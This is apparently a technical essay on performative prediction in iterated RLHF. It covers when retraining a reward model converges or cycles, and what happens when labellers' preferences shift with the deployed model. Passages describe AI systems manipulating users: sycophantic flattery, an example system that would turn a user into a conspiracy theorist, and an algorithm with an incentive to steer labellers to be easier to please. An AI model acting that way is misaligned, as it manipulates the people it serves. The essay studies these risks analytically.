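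Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. For example, the coin might land heads with probability 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecaster who starts at 50% observes 70% heads and retrains to forecast 70%. The coin then lands heads 74% of the time, and further retraining leads to forecasts of 74%, 74.8% and eventually 75%. The 75% forecast is stable because it matches how often the coin lands heads. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 83.3%, even though the coin then lands heads only 76.7% of the time. This forecast is too high, but it makes the coin more predictable, which lowers the expected squared error from 0.1875 at the stable forecast to 0.1833.

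Whether retraining converges depends on how strongly the data respond. The map D has sensitivity s if

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ s · ‖θ − θ′‖ for all θ and θ′.

Here W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. The convergence theorem also requires that the loss has curvature of at least c in the parameters, and that its gradient changes by at most L per unit change in the parameters or the data. Perdomo and colleagues write ε, γ and β for s, c and L. They prove that one round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most sL/c. If s < c/L, this factor is below 1, so repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point. In the coin example, each round reduces the distance to the stable point to a fifth of its previous value.

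Without such conditions, repeated retraining may never converge. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least ½, and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever, and no stable point exists. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also states that retraining has no convergence guarantee if the curvature, smoothness or sensitivity condition fails.

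Convergence doesn't guarantee a good model. Perdomo and colleagues show that every stable point lies within 2Ks/c of every optimal one, where K limits how fast the loss changes with the data, so the two are close when s is small. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems whose only stable point has the highest performative risk of any model, and some of these problems satisfy s < c/L. If D doesn't depend on θ, the stable and optimal models are both the solution of ordinary supervised learning.

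### Why the true reward is stable under every policy

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) apply this theory to the loop in an appendix to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. The deployed model is the reward model, and deploying it means training a policy against it and sampling that policy's responses, which become the next round's data. A reward model is stable if retraining on those responses gives the same reward model again. They point out that such a model would not be overoptimized, since it still performs as well as possible on the responses of the policy trained against it.

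With the six claims in place, we can say exactly which reward model is stable. The data in a round consist of pairs of responses and labels on those pairs. The policy determines how often each pair appears, but if the label law is fixed, it has no influence on the label once the pair is given. Take one pair, and let p be the true probability that the first response wins and q the probability under the fitted reward. The expected loss on this pair is

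−p · log q − (1 − p) · log(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

The label entropy H(p) doesn't depend on the fitted reward, and the divergence KL(p ‖ q) is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. The true reward r* gives q = p on every pair, so it minimizes the expected loss on each one. A policy can only change how the pairs are weighted, so r* also minimizes the average loss under any policy.

So r* minimizes the expected loss on data from every policy, including the one trained against r* itself, which makes it performatively stable. The argument needs no bound on sensitivity, because r* would still be the best fit to the new data even if a tiny change in the reward model led to a completely different policy. The same argument works for general preferences, with P* in place of r*. Munos and colleagues similarly remark that the ideal preference model depends only on the prompt and the two responses,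 not on the policies that produced them.

The true reward need not be the only stable point, because any reward function that agrees with r* on the pairs a policy produces fits that policy's data equally well. If a reward model wrongly gives a response a low score and the resulting policy never produces it, retraining has no data to correct the score. This is called the coverage problem. However, an exactly optimal KL-regularized policy gives nonzero probability to every response the reference policy can produce. With unlimited labels, the first round would therefore determine r* for all those responses, up to a shift per prompt. The earlier theorems use exploration to learn r* from a limited number of labels.

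This also explains why those theorems need far less data than the general theory. In Perdomo and colleagues' finite-sample extension, the number of samples per round grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, because the samples must capture a whole distribution that may move in many ways. If the label law is fixed and realizable, the loop only has to estimate one unchanging target, and d²/(γ²ε²) comparisons suffice in the linear case.

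The true reward is generally not performatively optimal if we measure loss by how well the reward model predicts labels. In the two-response example with a true gap of 1 and β = 0.5, suppose both responses in a pair come from the current policy. Under r*, the two responses differ in only 21% of pairs. In the rest, people compare identical answers and the label is a coin flip. A reward model with a gap of 0.57 leads to a more varied policy, whose responses differ in 37% of pairs. Its predictions for those pairs are slightly wrong, but fewer labels are coin flips, so the average loss falls from 0.670 to about 0.660. This reward model is still undesirable because its policy has a lower value J, so stability is a more useful property for the loop than performative optimality.

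### When the fitted class is too small

The stability argument breaks down if no function in the class gives the right probabilities. Suppose a prompt has three responses, a, b and c, with true rewards 0, 1 and 0.5. The reward model has one adjustable number θ and gives them the scores

r(a) = 0, r(b) = θ, r(c) = 2θ.

Response b is the best, but no θ can rank it first. In each round of a simple loop, people compare the two highest-scoring responses, and the developer refits θ to the new labels alone, with enough labels to determine the reward gap exactly.

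1. Start at θ = 1. The scores are 0, 1 and 2, so people compare b with c. The true reward of c is 0.5 lower than that of b. In the model, the difference r(c) − r(b) is θ, so the new fit is θ = −0.5.
2. At θ = −0.5 the scores are 0, −0.5 and −1, so people compare a with b. The true reward of b is 1 higher, and r(b) − r(a) is also θ, so the new fit is θ = 1.
3. The loop is back where it started.

The top-scoring response alternates between c and a forever and is never b. Each refitted reward model matches its own data perfectly. The labellers follow the same Bradley-Terry model throughout, but someone who sees only the sequence of fitted rewards could easily conclude that the labellers' tastes keep reversing.

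Munos and colleagues describe the same dependence when the class of rewards is unrestricted but preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. They show that the best-fitting reward under a policy π matches each response's average win rate against π, which changes with the policy. In the cycle of X, Y and Z, all three answers get equal rewards if the policy gives each a third of the time. If the policy almost never gives Z, the fit mostly reflects comparisons of X with Y, and X gets a reward log 2 ≈ 0.69 higher than Y. They prove that whenever the fit misstates some win probability, another policy that gives the same set of responses leads to a different reward function.

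They conclude that an RLHF developer has to relearn the reward model as the policy changes, whereas a preference model that takes both responses as input can keep improving. This advantage assumes the ideal case, in which the preference model can represent P*. They acknowledge that an approximate preference model, or one fitted to limited data, may also depend on which responses people compared.

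### How far the policy moves when the reward changes

The loop above jumps because it always compares the two top-scoring responses. A KL-regularized policy changes more gradually. Let r and r′ be two reward functions and π and π′ their optimal policies. At any one prompt, π′ falls short of the best value under r by β · KL(π′ ‖ π), and π falls short of the best value under r′ by β · KL(π ‖ π′). Adding the two shortfalls cancels the penalties for leaving the reference policy and gives

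β · [KL(π′ ‖ π) + KL(π ‖ π′)] = Σ_a (π(a) − π′(a)) · (r(a) − r′(a)).

Let ‖π − π′‖₁ be the total absolute change in probability, summed over responses, and ‖r − r′‖∞ the largest absolute change in reward. The right-hand side is at most the product of the two. Pinsker's inequality, which Munos and colleagues use in their own convergence proof, states that each divergence is at least half of ‖π − π′‖₁². Dividing through leaves

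‖π − π′‖₁ ≤ ‖r − r′‖∞ / β.

Adding the same constant to every response's reward doesn't change the policy, so we can choose the constant that makes the right-hand side smallest. In the two-response example, an error of 0.38 in the reward gap becomes an error of 0.19 on each response. At β = 0.5 the bound is 0.38, and the actual change is 0.21.

Without the penalty, no such limit exists. In another of Munos and colleagues' examples, three types of labeller each make up about a third of the population. If the share of one type rises from just below a third to just above it, the policy that maximizes the fitted reward switches from always giving one response to always giving another. With the penalty at β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, raising that share by two percentage points across the threshold lowers the first response's probability only from 37% to 30%.

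Wolf and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion, arguing that small changes in a reward model can lead to large changes in a policy trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), so the map from reward model to data generally lacks the limited sensitivity that the convergence theorem requires. The difference is partly due to the size of β, which their experiments set to 0.0001. Because 1/β is then 10,000, the bound rules nothing out for reward changes of 0.0002 or more, where it allows a policy change of 2, the largest possible. The bound also covers only exact optima, and PPO stops after a limited number of steps.

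Perdomo and colleagues define sensitivity by changes in parameters, while the bound above uses changes in reward. Two neural networks with very different parameters can compute nearly the same rewards, so their policies may be close. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) comes closer to the bound by reformulating the theory so that the induced data depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters.

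### What the penalty and old data do to the cycle

Suppose the policy in the three-response example is KL-regularized, with a reference policy that gives each response a third of the time. Both responses are drawn from the current policy, and θ is again refit to the new data alone with unlimited labels. At β = 0.3 the swings shrink, and θ settles near 0.13. At β = 0.1 they grow until θ alternates between −0.50 and 0.98. Starting from θ = 0, the first five fits are 0.24, −0.29, 0.87, −0.50 and 0.98. The swings begin to grow when β falls below about 0.24, because a weaker penalty lets the policy react so strongly to each refit that retraining overshoots.

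If the developer keeps the comparisons from all rounds, each new batch moves θ less than the one before, and θ approaches a fixed point near 0.07. If the developer uses only new data, the fixed point is the same, but θ moves away from it.

| Policy at β = 0.1 | θ | Most frequent response | Value J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | None, each a third | 0.50 |
| New data only, one round | 0.98 | c, nearly always | 0.39 |
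| New data only, the next round | −0.50 | a, 99% | −0.10 |
| All data kept, in the limit | 0.07 | c, 57% | 0.56 |
| Best policy for r* | None | b, 99% | 0.89 |

Both policies in the cycle are worse than the untrained reference policy. Keeping old data prevents this, but the class still cannot rank b first, and no other θ gives a value noticeably higher than 0.56.

Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that retraining on data from earlier rounds reaches a stable point in a broader class of problems than refitting to new data alone. The algorithms of Xiong and colleagues also pool data from all rounds, but to estimate a fixed r*.

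Wolf and colleagues' experiments test the choice on small language models. A frozen reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied all the labels, so the preference model was fixed by construction. They trained a policy with 410 million parameters and reward models with 70 or 160 million over four rounds, collecting new responses and labels for 1,000 prompts in each. After one round, training had pushed the policy so far that its reward under the labelling model fell below zero. After four rounds this no longer happened, whichever way they combined the data. Fitting the reward model to the comparisons from all rounds worked best.

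Most of the gain probably came from having more labels rather than from avoiding a cycle like the one above. By the fourth round, the full collection was four times as large as the newest batch. When Wolf and colleagues sampled from all rounds but kept the total size constant, the result was only slightly better than with the newest batch alone.

Improvement slowed after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. Reward models much smaller than the labelling model may have been unable to represent its preferences, which would leave an error that more rounds can't remove. A few thousand comparisons may also have been too few. The larger reward models did better, which fits the first explanation without ruling out the second.

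## When labels depend on the deployed policy

In the three-response example the loop cycled even though the labellers never changed, because the reward model was too simple to represent their preferences. Now suppose the reward model can represent any preferences, but people's preferences depend on the language model they have been using. Write r_π for the reward function behind the labels while policy π is in use:

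P_π(a beats b, given x) = σ(r_π(x,a) − r_π(x,b)).

The earlier theorems cover the special case in which r_π is the same function r* for every π.

Preferences can respond like this without anyone gaming the system. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* makes the same point about predictions in general, using driving routes as an example. Labels can also change while people's underlying values stay the same. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes interfaces designed to change the preferences people state without changing their reward function. If a deployed chatbot had that effect, r_π would describe how people label, and changes in it would be weak evidence of what is good for them. The rest of this section assumes the case most favourable to the theory, in which r_π measures what people value while π is in use.

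### Which policy counts as best

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, introduced rewards that depend on the deployed policy. In their framework the policy also changes how one state follows another, but if every prompt is a fresh draw, only the reward matters. Let

J(π; π′) = E[r_π′(x,a)] − β · E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))], with a drawn from π.

Let J(π; π′) be the value of policy π under the reward that holds while π′ is deployed. The performative value of π is J(π; π), its value under the reward that results from deploying π itself.

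Standard regret adds up J(π*) − J(π_t), where π* is the best policy for r*. Once the reward depends on the policy, "the best policy for r*" could mean at least three things:

- the best policy for the reward people had before any retraining, r_π_ref,
- the best policy for the reward they have now, r_π_t,
- the policy with the highest performative value.

If the reward is fixed, all three are the same policy. Mandal and colleagues give a small example, with two actions a and b, in which they differ. A policy that plays a with probability θ earns ½ − εθ from a and ½ + εθ from b, for some small positive ε. Always playing b is performatively stable and earns ½. A policy with θ = ¼ earns ½ + ε/8, because occasionally playing a raises the reward for b. A learner that always plays b has no regret under the current reward, but it earns ε/8 less per round than the policy with θ = ¼.

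### Two responses and two end points

A hypothetical example that uses the loop's own objective shows what retraining does. One prompt has two responses, the reference policy gives each half the time, and β = 0.1. The more often people see a response, the more they like it. If the current policy gives the first response with probability p, that response's reward exceeds the second's by κ(p − ½), where κ sets the strength of this effect.

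Suppose each round collects enough new labels to determine the current gap exactly. The formula for the optimal policy then gives the next probability:

p′ = σ(κ(p − ½)/β).

| Refits so far | p when κ = 0.3 | p when κ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 0.51 | 0.98 |

With κ = 0.3, p converges to ½ from any starting value. With κ = 0.8, it converges to about 0.98 if it starts above ½ and about 0.02 if it starts below. The value ½ is still a fixed point, but any small deviation from it grows.

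Random variation in the first batch of labels is enough to push the loop toward one response. Under the reference policy, the two responses have equal reward. If the first wins 5,050 of 10,000 comparisons, one standard deviation above an even split, the fitted gap is 0.02 and the next policy gives the first response with probability p = 0.55. Six rounds later, that probability is 98%. If chance had favoured the second response, the loop would have moved toward that one instead.

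The reward model fits its data at both end points. Near 0.98, the true gap is 0.38 and the first response wins 59.5% of comparisons. A reward model fitted to those labels predicts 59.5%, and the policy computed from it is the one already in use. Near 0.02, the first response wins 40.5% of comparisons, and the reward model predicts this correctly too. Collecting more labels would therefore not move the loop away from the end point it had reached.

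Keeping old labels slows this down. If the developer starts at p = 0.55 and fits the reward to equally large batches from all rounds, p reaches 0.84 after nine refits. The end points stay the same because the latest policy eventually dominates the data.

The loop has a single end point when κ is below 4β, which is 0.4 here, because the slope of the formula for p′ is never more than κ/(4β). The previous section's bound on how far the policy moves when the reward changes gives a more general condition. For a single prompt, suppose a change of policy shifts the rewards by at most s times the total change in probability, ignoring shifts common to all responses. Retraining then converges to a single policy whenever s < β. In the example, s is κ/4. Mandal and colleagues prove a similar result for problems with many states, using a quadratic penalty in place of KL. They show that for any sensitivity,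 repeated retraining converges if the penalty is large enough.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) finds the same two regimes in a richer model. Users repeatedly pick one of K generated items, following the Bradley-Terry rule when K = 2. The developer trains the next model on their picks, and users' tastes drift towards the average features of what the model produces. With no other training data, every item has its own equilibrium in which the model produces only that item and tastes match its features. If the developer mixes in enough data from a fixed reference distribution, the system has only one equilibrium and reaches it from any starting point.

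Wei and colleagues' proofs require strict conditions. When K = 2, the items have unrelated features, and choices have standard sharpness, the lock-in theorem applies only if the model already produces the winning item more than 95% of the time and tastes already lie close to that item. In the same case, the constant in their sensitivity lemma is about 139, so a contraction proof that uses this constant works only if users' picks make up less than 0.8% of the training data. Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Wei and colleagues also assume the rule for how tastes drift.

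### Why comparisons cannot rank the end points

The labels don't determine whether it is better to end near 0.98 or near 0.02, because they fix the gap between the two responses' rewards at each end point but not either reward itself. Exposure might make people like the first response more while the second always has reward 0. Or the first might always have reward 0 while exposure to it makes the second seem worse. Half the change might also occur in each, so that the reference policy's average reward is always 0.

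| Reward held at zero | Performative value near p = 0.98 | Performative value near p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Second response | 0.32 | −0.07 |
| First response | −0.07 | 0.32 |
| Reference policy's average | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The three rows give the same label probabilities under every policy, so a developer could not tell which row is right even with unlimited comparisons at every possible p.

Xiong and colleagues mention that developers typically set the reward's zero point so that the initial policy earns zero. In ordinary RLHF, this choice doesn't affect comparisons between policies, because the same reward function scores both policies and changing its zero point adds the same amount to both values. Performative value uses a different reward function for each policy, so the zero points no longer cancel.

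The problem arises for any r_π. If we add to r_π an amount c_π(x) that depends on the prompt and the deployed policy but not on the response, the label probabilities stay the same, and so do the fitted rewards, the retrained policies and the stable points. But the performative value of π changes by the average of c_π(x), which can be any number. We can therefore choose c_π to make any policy with a finite penalty performatively optimal.

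Mandal and colleagues' example depends on the zero point in the same way. If b instead has a constant reward of ½ and a has a reward of ½ − 2εθ, the gap between them is still 2εθ, so every comparison has the same probability as before. But the average reward becomes ½ − 2εθ², so always playing b is optimal as well as stable. Their framework avoids this ambiguity because the learner observes numerical rewards.

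*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives an algorithm that reaches a performatively optimal policy in polynomial time, whereas earlier algorithms aimed only at a stable one. The algorithm evaluates slightly altered policies to estimate how performative value changes with the policy. The theorem requires the penalty to outweigh the sensitivity of the environment. Without numerical rewards, however, even a strong penalty doesn't determine which policy is optimal. In the two-response example with κ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, performative value has a single peak, at p = 0.86 if the second response's reward is fixed and at p = 0.14 if the first response's reward is fixed. Retraining settles at p = ½ in both cases.

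The table shows how the loss per round at the two end points depends on the choice of comparator, for κ = 0.8 and β = 0.1.

| Comparator | Loss near p = 0.98 | Loss near p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy for the current reward | 0 | 0 |
| Best policy for the reward before retraining | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Performative optimum, second response fixed at 0 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Performative optimum, first response fixed at 0 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

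Comparisons determine the first two rows because each row scores both policies with one reward function. Each row also gives the same loss at both end points, so neither can help a developer choose between the end points.

Comparisons determine a policy's win rate, unlike its reward. At the end point near 0.98, people whose tastes the policy has shaped prefer its responses to the reference policy's 54.5% of the time. The win rate near 0.02 is also 54.5%, but it comes from people with different tastes. Each win rate measures how well a policy suits the people it has influenced, not whether they are better off than they would have been under the other policy. To rank the end points, a developer needs a quantity that means the same thing at both, such as the reward from an outside option, provided the policy can't affect that reward. Comparisons with the option can't confirm this condition,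 so it is a further assumption.

Even if reward could be measured perfectly, choosing which of a person's changing preferences to optimize would still be a question of values. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob initially scores the first exposure at −100, but once converted, he scores each further exposure at +100. A system that adds up Bob's reward as he experiences it will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead, while a system that uses only his initial reward function will not. But if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system that uses his initial reward function keeps him one.

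Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which of a person's reward functions should count. They find that each either can encourage influence people would object to or is too cautious to be useful. One of the cautious criteria accepts a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person might come to have. If doing nothing means keeping the reference policy, preference comparisons are enough to apply this test in the two-response example, because the test doesn't require comparing values across reward functions. Only the reference policy passes, because any shift towards one response is worse for people who have come to prefer the other.

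### Influence set to zero by assumption

The convergence theorems arguably sidestep the possibility that the deployed policy changes people's preferences. As the previous section explained, they assume that the policy affects the data only by determining which pairs people compare. Under this assumption, the policy has no influence on the distribution of labels for a given pair, whatever algorithm the developer uses, so the theorems prove convergence only to a fixed target.

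The theorems assume that the deployed policy affects labels only through the choice of pairs. But Xiong and colleagues describe the practice behind their formulation as deploying newly trained models to interact with crowdworkers, who then supply the next comparisons. This interaction could affect labels in other ways, and the formulation has no term for that. The assumption is still standard; *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats comparisons as noisy observations of a latent reward function.

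The proofs are valid if the label law is fixed, but labels that depend on the deployed policy limit how far we can read the theorems as showing that fresh feedback corrects a flawed reward model. The theorems show that new comparisons correct errors caused by too few labels or by responses nobody had compared, but not that they correct an influence on the labellers. In the two-response example with κ = 0.8, the new comparisons make that influence permanent. Carroll and colleagues make the related point that periodically refitting the reward model may not undo Bob's conversion, since once converted he asks to stay that way.

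A developer can check whether the distribution of labels has changed by asking people to judge old pairs again. In the example, the first response's win rate rises from 50% under the reference policy to 59.5% near p = 0.98. With about 430 labels on this pair at each of the two times, a standard test would detect the change 80% of the time. The test can't show whether the deployed model caused the change, and it can't detect a change that affects every response equally.

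Defenders of the theorems can reply that the assumption holds in some settings, that a richer definition of the prompt restores it, or that small violations do little harm.

### A judge that cannot change

The assumption is exactly true if the judge is a frozen reward model or a program that checks whether an answer is correct. The policy cannot alter such a judge, so r_π = r* holds by construction, as it did in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. The theorems then apply as far as their other assumptions hold.

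The reply also applies to some human labelling. Contractors who never use the deployed model and see few of its responses may come close to a fixed judge, though how close has to be measured.

A frozen judge avoids this problem because people don't supply the labels during training. The theorem then guarantees a policy that is nearly optimal according to the judge, which may reflect what people preferred when it was trained. If users' preferences change afterwards, the labels won't reflect the change. Experiments with a frozen judge also can't provide evidence that the policy has little influence on human labellers, because their design excludes that influence. If the developer retrains the judge on comparisons from people who use the current model, the judge is no longer frozen and the problem can return.

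### The labeller's state as part of the prompt

Suppose a labeller's preferences depend on some state s, such as how often they have seen each response. We can define an extended prompt (x, s) and a single reward function r*(x, s, a). The distribution of labels is then fixed again, given the extended prompt and the two responses. This works for any r_π that acts through such a state, and it seems to solve the problem completely.

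The theorems assume that each prompt is drawn independently from the same distribution, but in this setting later prompts depend on the deployed policy. This makes the task a reinforcement learning problem with states rather than a contextual bandit, in which actions don't affect later contexts. The proof steps that extend results from past prompts to the average future prompt therefore no longer apply.

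Part of the theory still applies when labels depend on the policy. The argument that the reward model can't keep mispredicting new comparisons holds for any sequence of prompts, so it also covers states that the policy has caused. If the developer could observe s, and the reward model could represent how s affects the labels, an online algorithm might still have low regret at the states it encounters. That regret compares the policy with the best response to each state once people are in it. In the two-response example, it is zero at both end points, even when their performative values differ by 0.38.

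To do better, the algorithm would have to choose policies partly for the states they lead to, which requires information about which states are better. Comparisons don't provide this, because a labeller has only one set of preferences at a time, so every comparison takes place within one state. The unknown c_π(x) therefore reappears as an unknown c(x, s). Carroll and colleagues similarly note that adding a person's changing preferences to the state doesn't settle which of those preferences should define the best policy.

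The changing data distribution is also hard to observe. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev et al., 2025) treats it as the state in a partially observable reinforcement learning problem.

Their results also show that planning over such states creates an incentive to steer them. Suppose an event has a true probability of 60%, and its probability next round will be the average of 60% and the current forecast. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy in the current round forecasts 60%, and the probability stays there. One who minimizes squared error over two rounds, giving the second a weight of 0.9, forecasts 66%. That lowers accuracy now but moves the next probability to 63%, where the event is easier to predict. An RLHF algorithm that planned over labellers' states could gain in the same way by making people easier to please. The standard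 theorems exclude this possibility because they assume a contextual bandit, in which actions don't affect later states.

### When the influence is small

Suppose a fixed reward function r̄ exists such that r_π(x,a) is within δ of r̄(x,a) for every policy π, prompt x and response a. Let J̄ be the KL-regularized value under r̄. The KL penalty is the same in both definitions, so any policy's performative value differs from its J̄ by at most δ. Take a policy π̂ whose J̄ is within ε of the maximum, and let π_P be performatively optimal.

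1. The performative value of π_P is at most J̄(π_P) + δ.
2. J̄(π_P) is at most J̄(π̂) + ε, because π̂ is nearly optimal for r̄.
3. J̄(π̂) is at most the performative value of π̂, plus δ.

Together, these imply that π̂ is within ε + 2δ of the performative optimum. For κ = 0.3 and a second response fixed at 0, we can take r̄ = 0 and δ = 0.15. Retraining settles at the best policy for r̄, so ε = 0 and the bound on the loss is 0.30, compared with an actual loss of 0.08.

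Results in performative reinforcement learning support the same conclusion. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) bounds the distance between stable and optimal policies. Chen and Huang prove that when their penalty condition fails, a policy at which performative value is nearly flat falls short of the optimum by at most an amount that shrinks as the environment's sensitivity decreases. This is the strongest of the three replies because it needs neither a frozen judge nor a model of the labeller.

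The ε in the bound refers to r̄, but the labels come from r_π. A reward model fitted to unlimited labels from one round recovers that round's reward up to a shift, and that reward can differ from r̄ by δ on every response. Any two of the reward functions r_π differ by at most 2δ, so the resulting policy may lose up to 4δ. If the loop has reached a stable policy, the loss is at most 2δ, because the policy is evaluated under the same reward that the loop fitted.

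With limited labels and linear rewards, the error can grow further. A shift of δ in each response's reward moves a label probability by up to δ/2. Unlike random noise, these shifts may not cancel out. Including them in the proof of the basic bound adds an error of order √d · δ/(2γ) to the fitted reward gaps. With d = 100 and a largest reward gap of 1, this is about 25δ, so δ = 0.01 could produce an error of about 0.25. This is a worst case from a loose proof, but collecting more labels does not remove the term.

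Behaviour can also change a lot when the harm, as the bound measures it, is small. If κ and β in the two-response example are both divided by ten, to 0.08 and 0.01, the end points stay near 0.98 and 0.02, because retraining depends only on the ratio of κ to β. With the second response's reward fixed at 0, the values of these end points are 0.032 and −0.007. Little reward is at stake, as the bound indicates, but chance variation in the first batch still determines which response almost everyone receives.

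The hardest premise to check is δ, because it limits changes in reward levels, while comparisons reveal only differences between rewards. Suppose that long use of a model lowers the reward people assign to every answer by the same large amount. Then δ is large, but every label probability stays the same, so a developer who asked people to judge old pairs again would not detect the drop.

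## Evidence on whether labellers' preferences stay fixed

Votes on Chatbot Arena show a pattern much like this hidden drop. Visitors to this public website read answers from two anonymous language models and either pick the better one or vote that both are bad. Chen (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1%, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. People became harder to satisfy, but on the whole their judgements of which model was better held steady.

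The rise appeared in every major language and persisted when Chen controlled for the prompts. The votes mildly support the assumption of a fixed label law, because people's relative judgements of unchanged models stayed about the same for more than a year. But nobody assigned the visitors to particular models, so we can't tell from the votes whether a particular deployed model changes its users' preferences. An average over many prompts could also hide shifts in opposite directions.

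### Where the labels come from

How plausible a fixed label law is depends mostly on who or what supplies the labels.

| Source of labels | Can the deployed policy change the label law? | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Program that checks answers | No | Someone edits the program |
| Frozen judge model | No | The developer replaces or retrains the judge |
| Contractors with written guidelines | Yes, if they use the model or read many of its responses | New guidelines, new staff or a differently worded question |
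| Users of the deployed product | Yes | Changes in who uses the product and for what |

Guidelines reduce the room for change but don't remove it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* cites earlier studies in which annotators had a lot of discretion over what counts as helpful, harmless or honest, and others in which people changed their labels when they believed the labels would train a system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. Such a labeller might penalize a fault more harshly in the current model than in an unfamiliar one. The probability of a given label would then depend on the deployed policy even though the labeller's taste had not changed.

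Contractors also differ in how much they see of the model. Anthropic's crowdworkers talked with the current models while labelling, so they were more like product users than like people judging a fixed list of texts.

### What the theory papers' experiments tested

The main language-model experiments in the theory papers used frozen judges. Xiong and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data, with the reward model UltraRM-13B as the judge. Offline DPO learned from a fixed set of 77,000 comparisons. The hybrid version of their algorithm started with 25,000 of these and requested 52,000 new labels over three rounds, for the same total.

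UltraRM-13B then scored the trained models' responses to new prompts. The hybrid method averaged 2.67 and offline DPO 2.15. GPT-4 also preferred the hybrid method on a sample of 100 prompts, with a score of 0.65 against offline DPO when ties count as half a win. The gain therefore held under both judges, which supports the idea that labels on new responses help more than the same number of labels on old ones. But with a frozen judge, the experiment would have had the same result even if real labellers adapted strongly to the model.

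In a larger experiment by Xiong and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model won 30.5% of comparisons with a version of GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, or 24.2% after correcting for length, following three rounds with UltraRM-13B as the labeller. They suspect that UltraRM-13B favours longer responses. If so, the bias is constant, and further rounds of labels from the same judge won't remove it.

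The XPO and SE-POPO experiments also took their labels from frozen models, both with 8 billion parameters. In the SE-POPO experiments, the model that supplied the labels also scored the results on two of the three test sets. The rest of the evaluation used public benchmarks, usually with GPT-4o as the judge. This change of judge between training and testing did not depend on which policy the developer deployed.

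### How the question changes the answer

A developer can also shift labels by asking for them differently. The experiments in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* used a simple game in which a vehicle crosses a grid. Each move subtracts a point, a coin adds one, and reaching the goal adds 50. The researchers taught people these rewards and then asked them to compare pairs of short paths.

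People can judge a path by its partial return (the number of points it collects) or by its regret (how far its decisions fall short of the best available). The two criteria can rank paths differently, for example when one path picks up a coin while heading away from the goal. The researchers tried to move people's labels towards one criterion or the other.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
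|---|---|---|---|
| Showed each path's partial return or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Trained people to use the criterion | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Gave the same training, then collected labels in a different game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Small (p < 0.05) | Not significant |

In the last row, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" and the group that moved towards partial return answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" The effect of a new wording can be hard to predict. In a version of the game with random teleports, the researchers asked ten people which path they would prefer to start with. They meant to encourage a third criterion, but the only significant shift was towards regret.

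The evidence on wording is weak because the groups were small. The tests compared individual labels, and each person gave dozens of them, so a few people's habits could look like an effect of the question's wording. The results may also matter less for chatbots because, as the researchers point out, most language-model training compares single responses, where the criteria largely coincide.

All participants learned the same reward function, so the experiments show changes in how people turn rewards into labels. They show that labels depend on elicitation, but they didn't test the effect of a deployed policy. A developer can avoid elicitation effects by asking the same question and giving labellers the same training in every round, but can't avoid policy effects by holding the policy fixed, because the purpose of the loop is to change it.

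### A steady taste for agreement

Much recent research on human feedback concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality than other responses, both when they read a hypothetical conversation and when they chatted with the model themselves. They also rated themselves 13% more likely to use the sycophantic model again.

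People seem to like sycophantic models even when they have tried others. In one study from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic model was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than the other participants to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Participants in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) also rated a strongly sycophantic model higher for respect than an objective one, with averages of 4.47 and 3.66.

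These results are evidence of a constant bias, which the loop would learn as part of r*. They measure people's preferences at one time, so they don't show that using the model changed them.

The finding about reuse suggests that the label distribution could change even if no rater's preferences do. Suppose half of raters prefer the agreeable response 70% of the time and the other half prefer it 40% of the time, so it wins 55% of comparisons. If a sycophantic update drives away enough of the second group that they make up only a quarter of raters, the agreeable response wins 62.5%. However, the study measured only whether people intended to return, not whether they did.

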